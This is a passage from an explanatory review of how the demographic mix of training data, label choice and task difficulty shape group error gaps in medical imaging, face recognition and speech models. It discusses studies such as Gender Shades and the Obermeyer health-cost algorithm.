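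### Group membership as a shortcut

Association skew can cause errors even in a group with many records. In the invented skin dataset, 10% of people with lighter skin have the cancer label, compared with 2% of people with darker skin. Suppose a pattern is 20 times as common in cancers as in harmless lesions. Before anyone looks at the lesion, the odds of cancer are 1 to 9 in lighter skin and 1 to 49 in darker skin. Finding the pattern multiplies both odds by 20, so the probability of cancer becomes 69% for the lighter-skinned patient and 29% for the darker-skinned one. A model that flags anything above 50% would flag only the lighter-skinned patient's lesion, although the two look the same.

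If skin cancer really is that much rarer among the clinic's darker-skinned patients, 29% is the correct estimate. If the label is rarer because doctors missed cases, or because the hospitals collected few photographs of cancers in darker skin, the model has learned a shortcut that will fail. More records with the same association would only make the model use that shortcut more consistently.

A model can be worse for some groups even if its data has no column for race or sex. Hardt points out that other information usually reveals both, and *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) notes that medical images can carry demographic information that models may use. However, demographic information in a model doesn't necessarily affect its answers. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites work on chest X-rays that distinguishes what a model encodes from what its final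 layer uses, and other work showing that removing the information does not guarantee fair results.

Removing information about group membership from a model can even add errors. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) considers methods that force a model's internal representations of patients to have the same distribution in every group. If a disease is more common in one group, this limits the model's accuracy, and the entire loss of accuracy may fall on one group. A related method matches the groups separately among the sick and the healthy. If one group's patients are more severely ill, this method gives the same internal representation to a mild case in one group and a serious case in the other.

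In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image models to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Most of the blond people in it are women, so a model could use gender as a shortcut. Blond men were the smallest group. The researchers gave small groups extra weight in training to counter the majority's influence, but the smallest model still had an error rate of 25.6% on new photographs of the group it classified least accurately. As the models grew, their errors on the training photographs fell to zero, but this worst-group error on new photographs rose above 60%.

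The large models had memorised the blond men in the training set. They classified those photographs correctly using patterns that did not carry over to other blond men. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, giving some of them extra weight makes little difference.

A simulation in the same paper suggests why large models rely on a false clue and memorise the exceptions. Each of the 3,000 training examples had a noisy genuine clue to the label and a much clearer false clue that agreed with the label in 90% of cases. A model that relies on the false clue has to memorise the 300 exceptions. The best rule based on the genuine clue alone would get about 16% of examples wrong, so a model that relies on it would have to memorise roughly 480. Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend towards whichever solution needs less memorising, which here is relying on the false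 clue. When the false clue agreed with the label only half the time, relying on it would have left 1,500 exceptions, and large models did better on the worst group than small ones.

### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues divide each group's error into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh random dataset of the same size. Noise is the error that would remain even with the best possible rule for the recorded information, because two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Bias is the error that comes from the difference between the model's typical prediction and that best rule. (This is the statistical sense of the word, not prejudice.) Variance is the error that comes from predictions changing from one training set to the next. For groups 0 and 1, with N, B and V for the three parts:

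error of a group = N + B + V

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For simple error rates, the parts of the error are weighted averages over people. Variance is subtracted for people whose typical prediction is wrong, because training on an unusual dataset may correct that prediction.

The invented figures below show how the parts add up:

| Part | Error in A | Error in B | Difference | What can reduce it |
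|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 5% | 8% | 3 points | Recording more about each person |
| Bias | 1% | 4% | 3 points | A model flexible enough to fit both groups |
| Variance | 1% | 8% | 7 points | More records, especially from B |
| Total | 7% | 20% | 13 points | |

With unlimited data and the same kind of model, the variance would disappear and the gap would shrink from 13 points to 6. The single threshold in the blood-test example is a case of bias. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would not reduce that bias, and changing the proportions would only move errors between A and B.

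Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero between them without new information or added bias or variance. In practice, adding bias or variance can mean making the model worse for the group it serves better.

They tested the approach on Adult, the US census records described earlier, by predicting whether people earn more than $50,000. The model missed high earners at different rates for men and women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records, without changing its mix, cut the difference by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data of the same kind, differences of about 4 percentage points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false alarms would remain.

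About two-thirds of these records describe men, yet the model's overall error rate was about 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. A likely reason is noise, since one method put the unavoidable error between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. But among people in executive and managerial jobs, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded information may explain managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, finer job categories could help more than more records would.

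Retraining a model on random parts of a dataset gives an estimate of the variance term in the decomposition, but the noise and bias terms are hard to estimate when each record contains many variables. The theory also assumes that the training data come from the population on which the model will be judged, so it doesn't capture a shortcut that works in one hospital and fails in another.

### How a group's loss depends on its count

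Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, propose a formula for a group's loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are:

loss ≈ σ² / (group count)^p + τ² / (total count)^q + δ

The first term falls as the group's own count grows, and the second falls as the total grows, regardless of which group the added records come from. The last term, δ, is a constant that more data cannot reduce. The constants σ² and τ² set the size of the first two terms, and p and q set how quickly they shrink. For example, suppose age affects a measurement in the same way in both groups, but each group has a different baseline. Everyone's records then help to estimate the effect of age, while only a group's own records help to estimate its baseline.

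As an illustration, let a group's loss be 2/√(group count) + 1/√(total count) + 0.05. If 500 of 10,000 records come from group B, its loss is 0.089 + 0.010 + 0.050, or about 0.149. Raising B's count to 5,000 while keeping the same total lowers its loss to 0.028 + 0.010 + 0.050, or about 0.088.

Adding 10,000 records from group A to the original dataset would lower group B's loss only from 0.149 to 0.147, while adding 500 records from group B would lower it to 0.123.

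If the total is fixed, however, every record from B takes the place of one from A. The table shows the effect of different allocations when B is 5% of the population and both groups follow the formula above:

| B's share of the training set | B's loss | A's loss | Average over the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (proportional) | 0.1494 | 0.0805 | 0.0840 |
| 12% | 0.1177 | 0.0813 | 0.0831 |
| 30% | 0.0965 | 0.0839 | 0.0845 |
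| 50% (equal) | 0.0883 | 0.0883 | 0.0883 |

The average loss is lowest when B supplies about 12% of the records, which is more than twice its share of the population but far less than half the dataset. Each additional record from a group lowers that group's loss by less than the one before. In the proportional dataset, one more record from B lowers B's loss about 83 times as much as one more record from A lowers A's loss. A's improvement counts 19 times as much in the average because A has 19 times as many people, but the record from B still lowers the average over four times as much. When B reaches about 12%, one more record from either group lowers the average by the same amount. Rolf and colleagues prove that when all groups have the same constants, the best allocation for the average never gives a small group less than its share of the population.

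A developer who instead wanted to make the worst group's loss as low as possible would split the records equally in this example. If B were harder to learn, with 4 instead of 2 in the first term, the share for B that minimizes the average loss would rise to about 18%, and equal losses would require B to have 80% of the records. If the first term were zero for both groups, the allocation would make no difference.

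Real data follow the formula loosely. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to five datasets, including skin images grouped by age, with one minus the AUC as the loss. For patients aged 55 and over, p was about 0.2, and younger patients' records seemed to have little effect. With p at 0.2, halving the first term takes 32 times as many records from older patients, compared with four times as many in the illustration. Younger patients did benefit from a larger total number of records. Such differences may depend partly on how far a model separates the groups internally, which a later section covers.

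The fitted constants were uncertain, and the researchers warn against relying too heavily on their exact values. In one test, they used each of ten random pilot samples of book reviews to recommend how to divide a new training set of 40,000 between two genres. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

More data sometimes made a model worse, contrary to another of the formula's assumptions. Of the 16,965 skin images available for training, 7,401 came from a study that contained only benign lesions. Leaving that study out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

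### When the labels are wrong

Giving every group its exact share of the data doesn't fix labels that measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The tool was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its training label was each patient's medical costs over the following year. The tool did not use race as an input.

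The researchers compared its scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An audit that compared predictions with labels would have found almost nothing wrong.

But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. To explain the difference in cost, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, patients' distrust, and doctors' bias. At the score that automatically qualified people for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. In a simulation that selected patients so that the two groups were equally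 sick at that cut-off, the Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Adding more Black patients to the training data would not have corrected this, because the model would only have learned their lower costs more precisely. Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients and inputs, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The tool's manufacturer then used its own national data to test a label that combined health and cost. Before the change, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The new label reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

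A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared the same three labels on a subset of 1,024 patients balanced by race, so a difference between labels can't come from one group having fewer records.

### When the task is harder for one group

Equal counts and accurate labels don't guarantee equal errors. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the same mistake in a shared model can cause larger errors for one group than another. Suppose a model's estimate of the effect of each extra year of age is off by 0.1. Its predictions will be off by at most 1 for patients within ten years of the average age, but by up to 3 for a group whose ages extend 30 years either side of the average, even if both groups supplied the same number of records.

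A model is also not always most accurate for the largest group. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. White patients were 70.8% of the total, but error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who were only 3.4%. Error was much higher for Black patients, who were 8.8% of the total, even though their death rate (10.9%) was similar to that of Hispanic patients (10.3%). Error was highest for the "Other" category, which was 14.8% of the data.

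Group size alone doesn't explain that ranking, but it could account for part of each group's error. To find out how much, researchers would have to train models on different mixes of the same hospital's records. The next section covers experiments of this kind.

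## What happens when only the mix of the training data is changed?

Researchers can measure the effect of a skewed mix most directly by changing the mix and keeping everything else the same. They draw several training sets of equal size from one collection, each with different subgroup shares. They then train the same kind of model on each set and test all the models on the same people. If results for women improve as their share of the training set rises, the mix is the cause, because only the mix and chance differed between the models.

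Other comparisons make it harder to tell whether the demographic mix caused a gap. A gap between groups within a single model may come from the wrong labels or harder cases described in the previous section. When two models are trained on different collections, those collections differ in image quality, labels and size as well as in who is in the data.

The results of a controlled experiment can still be hard to interpret. If the training sets with more women also contain more disease, either difference could explain the results. Retraining at the same mix gives slightly different results each time, so a single run at each mix is weak evidence. Because the total number of examples is fixed, a group's share and its count change together, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

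The results can also answer two different questions. Take these invented AUCs:

| Training set | AUC for women | AUC for men |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Half women, half men | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| All women | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Women's AUC rises by 0.05 from the first row to the last, so the mix affects how well the model works for them. But men have the higher AUC in every row, so the mix can't be the only cause of the gap. Some published studies mainly compare one group's results across different mixes, while others mainly compare men and women within the same mix, so they seem to disagree more than they do.

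### Chest X-rays

*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained a model to detect 14 conditions, such as pneumonia and hernia, using images from a public US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Images of women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training data. Each condition had the same number of cases among the images of men as among those of women, so changing the mix did not change the label counts. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured AUC separately for men and women.

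Models trained only on men did consistently worse on women than models trained only on women, and vice versa. Even when one sex supplied 25% of the images, its average AUC across the 14 conditions was significantly lower than with balanced data. But raising either sex's share from half of the training set to all of it did not significantly improve results for that sex. The tendency was the same with two other network designs and in CheXpert, a second large X-ray collection.

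The 20 splits reuse the same pool of patients, so they overlap, and significance tests that treat them as independent probably overstate the certainty. The labels are also a weakness because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two collections but only one image per patient. Patients in the NIH data have between one and 184 X-rays each. Weng and colleagues trained a separate model for each disease on sets with 0%, 50% or 100% women, over ten splits, and tested each model on equal numbers of men and women.

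The mix of the training data wasn't the only cause of the gap. For most combinations of disease and dataset, the sex that supplied more of the training images didn't always have the better results. The clearest case was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. In the NIH data, men had better results at every mix, even when the model had trained only on women. In CheXpert, women had better results.

That reversal is hard to explain by anatomy, because the differences between men's and women's chests don't reverse from one hospital to another. Weng and colleagues tested the leading anatomical theory, that breast tissue hides part of the lungs, by cropping the bottom two-fifths off every image, and the gap remained. They also trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other. The gap was large only when the test images came from the NIH, whichever collection the model had trained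 on. Something about the NIH images or labels therefore seems to produce much of the gap, and changing the training mix would not remove that part.

The two X-ray studies conflict less than they first appear to. Larrazabal and colleagues mainly compared results for one sex across different training mixes, while Weng and colleagues mainly compared the sexes within each mix. Weng and colleagues also found that the mix affected results, strongly for some diseases. An average over 14 conditions can also hide gaps in opposite directions.

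How images are sampled may explain part of the remaining difference. Suppose one man with a collapsed lung had 150 X-rays during a long hospital stay. He counts as 150 male cases if a study uses every image, but only once if it uses one image per patient. If every image is used and his X-rays are easy to read, men's results will look good whatever the training mix. A few such patients could make results look better for men in one collection and for women in another.

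Label errors could have a similar effect. The software that labels these X-rays can misread "no change from previous" as "no finding", which labels a sick patient's follow-up image as healthy. Most of these errors would occur in patients with many follow-ups. If one sex had more follow-ups, test results for that sex would be worse whatever the training mix.

Weng and colleagues looked for signs of label errors by choosing each patient's image either at random or with a preference for images that carried the disease label. Preferring diseased images gave considerably better results, particularly in the NIH data, which they interpret as evidence of wrong "no finding" labels. But this method could also have improved the results by making the two groups easier to tell apart, because if any diseased image puts a patient in the diseased group, the healthy group contains only people with no diseased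 image. The improvement therefore doesn't show how common the label errors are. Unlike Larrazabal and colleagues, Weng and colleagues also did not equalise disease rates between the sexes, so their training sets could differ in their number of cases as well as in their share of women.

A third X-ray study reported almost no effect from changing the sex mix. Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues (2022), in *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches*, trained models to tell COVID-19 from normal X-rays, from other pneumonia, and from both together. They tried 11 mixes, from all women to all men in steps of ten percentage points, with 1,400 images and five repeats each. Mean accuracy stayed between 97.0% and 98.9%. They also describe the effect that Larrazabal and colleagues found as slight.

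This is weak evidence that the mix is harmless. The accuracies are for men and women together, so a rise for one sex could offset a fall for the other. There was also little room for a difference to appear, because the accuracies correspond to between three and eight mistakes on the 280 images, a fifth of the total, that the researchers kept for testing.

A bigger problem is that the COVID-19 X-rays came from a Spanish hospital group and all the others from an American collection. A model could score almost perfectly by recognising the hospital's equipment or image processing, and that shortcut would work equally well for both sexes. The researchers also changed the sex ratio only among the COVID-19 patients and kept the comparison patients at half men and half women. Their extreme sets therefore had association skew too. For example, when all the COVID-19 patients were women, every man in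 the data was free of the disease.

The same team trained models on one age band at a time and found that, in all three tasks, accuracy was slightly but consistently better on ages close to those in the training set. However, the training sets ranged from 116 to 2,992 images, and the smallest would probably have produced worse models at any age.

### Skin lesions

Raumanns and colleagues tested seven mixes of men and women, with women making up 0%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 100% of each set. They used the ISIC archive, a public collection of skin photographs taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument, and kept one image per patient, which left 35,884 images. An optimisation program then selected sets that met the exact ratios. Each set contained about 4,400 images for training and for choosing between versions of the model, with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions and of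 patients above and below 60. They ran every mix five times and tested the models on sets balanced by sex.

The difference in AUC between the sexes depended on the mix, but it took a greater skew to favor women than to favor men. With ordinary training, AUC was higher for men when they supplied 75% or more of the images. It was about equal for both sexes when the training set was balanced and when women supplied 75% or even 95% of the images. AUC was higher for women only when the training set contained no men.

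In the set with 95% women, about 220 images of men were enough for the models to perform as well on men as on women, but in the set with 95% men, the same number of images of women was not enough to bring performance on women up to that on men. The effect of sample size described in the previous section can't explain this difference by itself, since the two sets have the same counts with the sexes swapped. Raumanns and colleagues suspect that the models rely on visual cues specific to men, such as body hair, but they did not test this directly.

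They also tried two other training methods. One made the model predict the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis, in the hope that it would learn more general features. The other penalised the model for internal features that revealed the patient's sex. Both methods helped mainly in sets made up mostly or entirely of women, and left a gap in the male-majority sets, where ordinary training had worked least well for women.

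Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests because they considered five runs per mix too few, so the broad pattern is more trustworthy than the result at any one mix. The pattern also may not hold for other images. They tested the same models on smartphone photographs from Brazil and on a second dermatoscope collection. AUC fell on both, and on the dermatoscope collection men's and women's results stayed much closer together whatever the training mix. They also point to a commercial skin-cancer network that was trained mostly on data from men but showed no significant difference by sex. Its developers had more than 150,000 images, and Raumanns and colleagues suggest that a large enough dataset may make up for the skew.

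The outcome was different for age. The researchers divided patients into five age bands and built younger, balanced and older training mixes. With all three, AUC was highest for patients aged 50 and under and generally declined with age. The mix did have smaller effects. For example, the model performed better for patients in their seventies when trained on the balanced mix than on the younger one.

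These three training sets differed in size, so it helps to work out how many images each age band contributed:

| Training images | Younger mix | Balanced mix | Older mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 50 and under | 1,659 | 824 | 117 |
| Aged over 80 | 237 | 824 | 822 |
| All ages | 4,740 | 4,120 | 2,348 |

The youngest band had 93% fewer images in the older mix than in the younger mix. Its AUC fell only slightly, and it still did better than the over-80s, who had seven times as many images in the older mix. A shortage of older patients can't explain that gap. The table also shows that the over-80s had almost the same number of images in the balanced and older mixes. This is a weakness in the design, because comparing those two mixes gives little evidence of what more images of very old patients would do.

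Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles, spots and visible blood vessels make lesions harder to judge in older skin. The way they divided the ages may also have made results look better for the youngest group. Its malignant lesions came mostly from patients close to 50, while its benign ones came from patients of all ages up to 50. A model could therefore often be right by classifying lesions on younger skin as benign.

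### Faces

Face recognition software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. Developers train it on photographs of thousands of people, with many images of each, so a group can be underrepresented by having few people, few images per person, or both. Most of the experiments on ethnicity use the BUPT-BalancedFace training collection, which has 7,000 people in each of four categories that its makers called African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. The usual test has 6,000 pairs of photographs for each category. In half of the pairs, both photographs show the same person, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

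The most recent result on balanced training data comes from *SynthFaces* (2026), which presents a demographically balanced set of artificial faces. A model trained on it had an average ratio of 1.10 between the error rates of the worst-served and best-served racial groups, compared with 1.53 for a model trained on another artificial set, Vec2Face. But the two sets also differ in how software generated the faces, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mix. The model trained on the balanced set also had lower overall accuracy, and a ratio can improve while everyone's results get worse. For example, a model with error rates of 6.6% and 6.0% for two groups has a ratio of 1.1, while a model with rates of 3% and 2% has a ratio of 1.5 but makes fewer errors for both groups.

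Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, provide a cleaner comparison. They made four training sets of 24,500 people. In each one they removed a random half of the people in one category and kept all 7,000 in each of the others. These are the accuracies:

| Category halved in training | African pairs | Asian pairs | Caucasian pairs | Indian pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
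| African | 91.92% | 93.82% | 96.08% | 94.28% |
| Asian | 93.45% | 92.95% | 96.43% | 94.67% |
| Caucasian | 93.48% | 93.80% | 95.60% | 94.63% |
| Indian | 93.38% | 93.85% | 96.30% | 94.02% |

In every column, the model trained on only half of that category's data scored lowest. It fell below the average of the other three models by 1.5 percentage points for African pairs, 0.9 for Asian, 0.7 for Caucasian and 0.5 for Indian. Chance typically moves an accuracy based on 6,000 pairs by about 0.3 points, and each figure comes from one training run. The smallest gap is therefore uncertain, and the agreement across all four columns is stronger evidence than any single figure.

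The table also shows that Caucasian pairs had the highest accuracy even when Caucasian people were only 14% of the training set and each other category was 29%. In the full collection, with equal numbers of people in every category, accuracy was still 96.7% for Caucasian pairs and 93.4% for African pairs.

It also mattered which people the researchers removed. Neto and colleagues scored how confidently a classifier placed each person in their recorded category. Accuracy on African pairs was 92.8% when they kept the 3,500 African people with the highest scores, and 90.0% when they kept the 3,500 with the lowest. That 2.8-point difference was almost twice the loss from randomly removing half of the group. Some low-scoring people may have been mislabeled. For Asian and Caucasian people, the choice made hardly any difference.

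Removing a group altogether reduced accuracy far more. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) trained a similar network on the same collection, leaving out one category at a time. Accuracy on African pairs fell from 92.9% to 80.3% when the training set had no African faces. That training set was also a quarter smaller, but its size probably explains little of the drop, because accuracy on African pairs fell by only about one point when Neto and colleagues randomly removed a quarter of the people from all categories. Together, the two studies suggest that removing the first half of a group lowers accuracy on that group by a point or two, and removing the second half lowers it by around ten more.

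An equal mix may not give the most even results across racial categories. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) compared 89 mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person. The highest average accuracy came from a set that was 75% African and 25% Caucasian, and the most even accuracy from one that was 25% African and 75% Asian. A mildly skewed mix, with 30% African people and 23.3% from each other category, gave more even results than equal shares did, with the same overall accuracy of about 75%.

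These exact percentages are not a reliable guide for other datasets. The best of 89 results tends to be partly luck, and equal accuracy across groups can mean that a model is equally poor for everybody. With only 90,000 training images, the models were also much weaker than those of Neto and colleagues. In addition, faces filled more of the frame in the Asian and Indian training photographs than in the test photographs. Still, the experiment is good evidence that equal shares do not necessarily produce equal accuracy.

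*The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* (2022) partly supports that finding. On average, accuracy varied most between races for models trained on a single race and least for models trained on all of them. But the size of this variation also differed considerably among models trained on the same number of races. Models trained with African faces tended to have more even accuracy across races, while those trained with Caucasian but no African faces were among the least even. The paper attributes some of this to differences in photo quality.

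For gender, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, trained models on five mixes with the same numbers of people and images. They used two training collections and three training methods, and tested every model on four groups of photographs. They set each threshold so that the software would wrongly match only one in 100,000 pairs of different people, then measured how many genuine pairs it recognised. Their most accurate combination gave these results on police photographs of white Americans:

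| Women in the training set | Women's pairs recognised | Men's pairs recognised | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.9% | 99.5% | 4.6 points |
| 25% | 96.5% | 99.2% | 2.7 points |
| 50% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 1.8 points |
| 75% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 1.0 point |
| 100% | 97.7% | 90.9% | −6.8 points |

Each sex did worst when it was absent from the training set. Between 25% and 75%, women's results changed by about one point and men's by less. The equal mix did not give equal results here, and in 22 of the 24 combinations of collection, method and test, balanced training left men ahead. (In the other two, women led once and the sexes tied once, at a recognition rate close to zero.)

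For the best combination, the gap between men and women was smallest in all four tests when the training data was 75% women. The paper's abstract mistakenly attributes the smallest gap to a set with more men. On one of the tests, which used celebrity images of very mixed quality, even the model trained on the 75% mix recognised 38% of men's pairs and only 24% of women's. Training on women alone gave women their best result in just 6 of the 24 combinations, while training on men alone gave men theirs in 20.

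These figures are uncertain. For the better of the two training collections, software had guessed each person's gender from the photographs. The other collection contained mislabelled images, and some models trained on it failed almost completely. A later review, *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), also finds no support for the idea that balanced training data equalise accuracy between men and women.

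### Speech

Speech recognition turns a recording into text, and researchers usually score it by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words actually spoken. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, started with the small version of Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI. They gave it further training on 2,671 audiobook recordings, in 11 mixes from no women to all women, and tested every version on the same 33 speakers. These are some of the results:

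| Women in the further training | Women's word error rate | Men's word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.7% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 8.5% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| 80% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 7.6% | 9.5% |

ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that a mix with 60% to 70% women gives the best compromise between accuracy and fairness, but their data don't support such a precise range. Between the 70% and 80% mixes, the error rate rose by more than two points for both sexes. If the shares of women and men were responsible, the two rates would probably have moved in opposite directions. A likelier cause is something else that differed between runs, such as which recordings were in the training set. Readers can't check this because the paper reports only one result per mix.

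Averaging several mixes removes some of this noise. Women's average error rate was 8.6% both in the five mixes where women were a minority and in the five where they were a majority. Men's rose from 9.0% in the first group to 9.4% in the second. So the mix had no visible effect on women and perhaps a small one on men. But Whisper had already been trained on a very large amount of speech, so even the version with "0% women" had probably been trained on many women's voices. The experiment varied only the mix in a final round of training, which may matter much less than the mix in the first.

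The effect was clearer for a group whose speech differs more. *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (2025) reports on recognisers trained on several mixtures of ordinary speech and speech from people with a cleft lip or palate, a condition that affects how they form sounds. Including cleft speech lowered the overall error rate considerably and improved the fairness score for both sexes, but a large gap remained with every mixture. With one mixture, the word error rate was 23.0% for men with a cleft and 4.1% for men without. For women, the rates were 36.2% and 10.0%, but these are less reliable because the test set had only eight recordings of women without a cleft.

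### The experiments side by side

The studies use different measures, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable between rows.

| Study | Attribute | Mix tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larrazabal and colleagues | Sex, chest X-rays | 0% to 100% women, in steps of 25 points | Lower AUC for a sex with 25% or less; no significant gain from going above 50% |
| Weng and colleagues | Sex, chest X-rays | 0%, 50%, 100% women | Depends on the disease; some gaps persist at every mix, and one reverses between datasets |
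| Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues | Sex, COVID-19 X-rays | 11 mixes, 0% to 100% women | Little change in overall accuracy; no separate accuracies for men and women |
| Raumanns and colleagues | Sex, skin lesions | Seven mixes, 0% to 100% women | Women do worse in male-majority sets; men do worse only when absent |
| Raumanns and colleagues | Age, skin lesions | Younger, balanced, older | Youngest patients do best under every mix |
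| Neto and colleagues | Ethnicity, faces | One of four groups halved | Accuracy for that group falls by 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| Huber and colleagues | Ethnicity, faces | One of four groups removed | Accuracy on African pairs falls by 12.7 points, in a training set a quarter smaller |
| Gwilliam and colleagues | Race, faces | 89 mixes of four groups | Equal shares are neither the most accurate nor the most even |
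| *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias* | Race, faces | One, several or all races | Results least even, on average, with one race and most even with all |
| Albiero and colleagues | Gender, faces | 0% to 100% women, in steps of 25 points | Balanced data usually leave men ahead; best model most even at 75% women |
| ElGhazaly and colleagues | Gender, speech | 11 mixes, 0% to 100% women | No clear trend; one result per mix |
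| *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* | Cleft lip or palate, speech | Several mixtures | Including the group's speech lowers errors, but a large gap remains |

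## Can the errors of systems in use be traced to their training data?

Researchers can run experiments like those in the previous section only if they control the training data. They usually have to audit commercial products from outside, by giving them examples with known answers and comparing error rates across groups. An audit can detect and measure a performance gap but can rarely establish its cause, because few companies publish the demographic makeup of their training sets and few laws require them to.

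### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The best-known audit tested software that classifies a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided the Fitzpatrick type of each person. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, which misclassified these shares of each group:

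| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

None of the companies mentioned training data in their documentation. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up 80% and 86% of two public face datasets. The companies' three private datasets may well have had a similar skew, but this is a guess based on the public ones.

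"Gender Shades" also checked whether photo quality could explain the gap, since the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less varied poses than the African ones. The South African portraits were consistent in quality and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. On these alone, the products still misclassified the gender of 24% to 36% of darker women and at most 1.6% of lighter men, so differences between the parliaments' photographs are an unlikely cause. The camera could still contribute, because default settings often expose lighter skin better, even in the same room.

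The three products may also have failed for different reasons. Face++ misclassified a third of darker women but almost no darker men, as one would expect if a misplaced threshold made it classify too many darker faces as male. IBM's and Microsoft's products did worse on darker men as well as darker women, so a misplaced threshold can't fully explain their errors. Outsiders couldn't investigate Microsoft's or Face++'s product further because both returned only "male" or "female", without a score.

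Microsoft, Face++ and IBM received the audit results in December 2017, and the public learned of them in February 2018. All three companies soon released new versions. In a repeat of the test on 21 August 2018, the error rate for darker women was 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17.0% for IBM. Among products the first audit had not covered, Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. Neither misclassified any lighter men.

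The portraits were the same both times, so they must have contained enough information to classify most darker women correctly. In June 2018 Microsoft announced that it had expanded and revised its training and test data, started new data collection focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. Any of these changes could have narrowed the gap, so the improvement doesn't show why the earlier versions failed.

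Microsoft could have separated the effects of the new data and the new classifier by publishing error rates for the old and new classifiers, each trained once on the old data and once on the new. Suppose the error rate for darker-skinned women was 21% with the old classifier and old data, 8% with only the data changed, 18% with only the classifier changed and 1.5% with both changed. Most of the improvement would then have come from the data. Only the company, and not an outside auditor, can run this comparison.

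Reported error rates also depend on how a company scores its product. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, about a fifth of what the outside retest found, but it counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020, so nobody can retest the product now.

### Face recognition tests at NIST

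NIST, the US standards institute, runs much larger audits of face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST tests it on photographs the developers never see. The software can make two kinds of error: a false match, when it links photographs of two different people, and a miss, when it fails to link two photographs of the same person.

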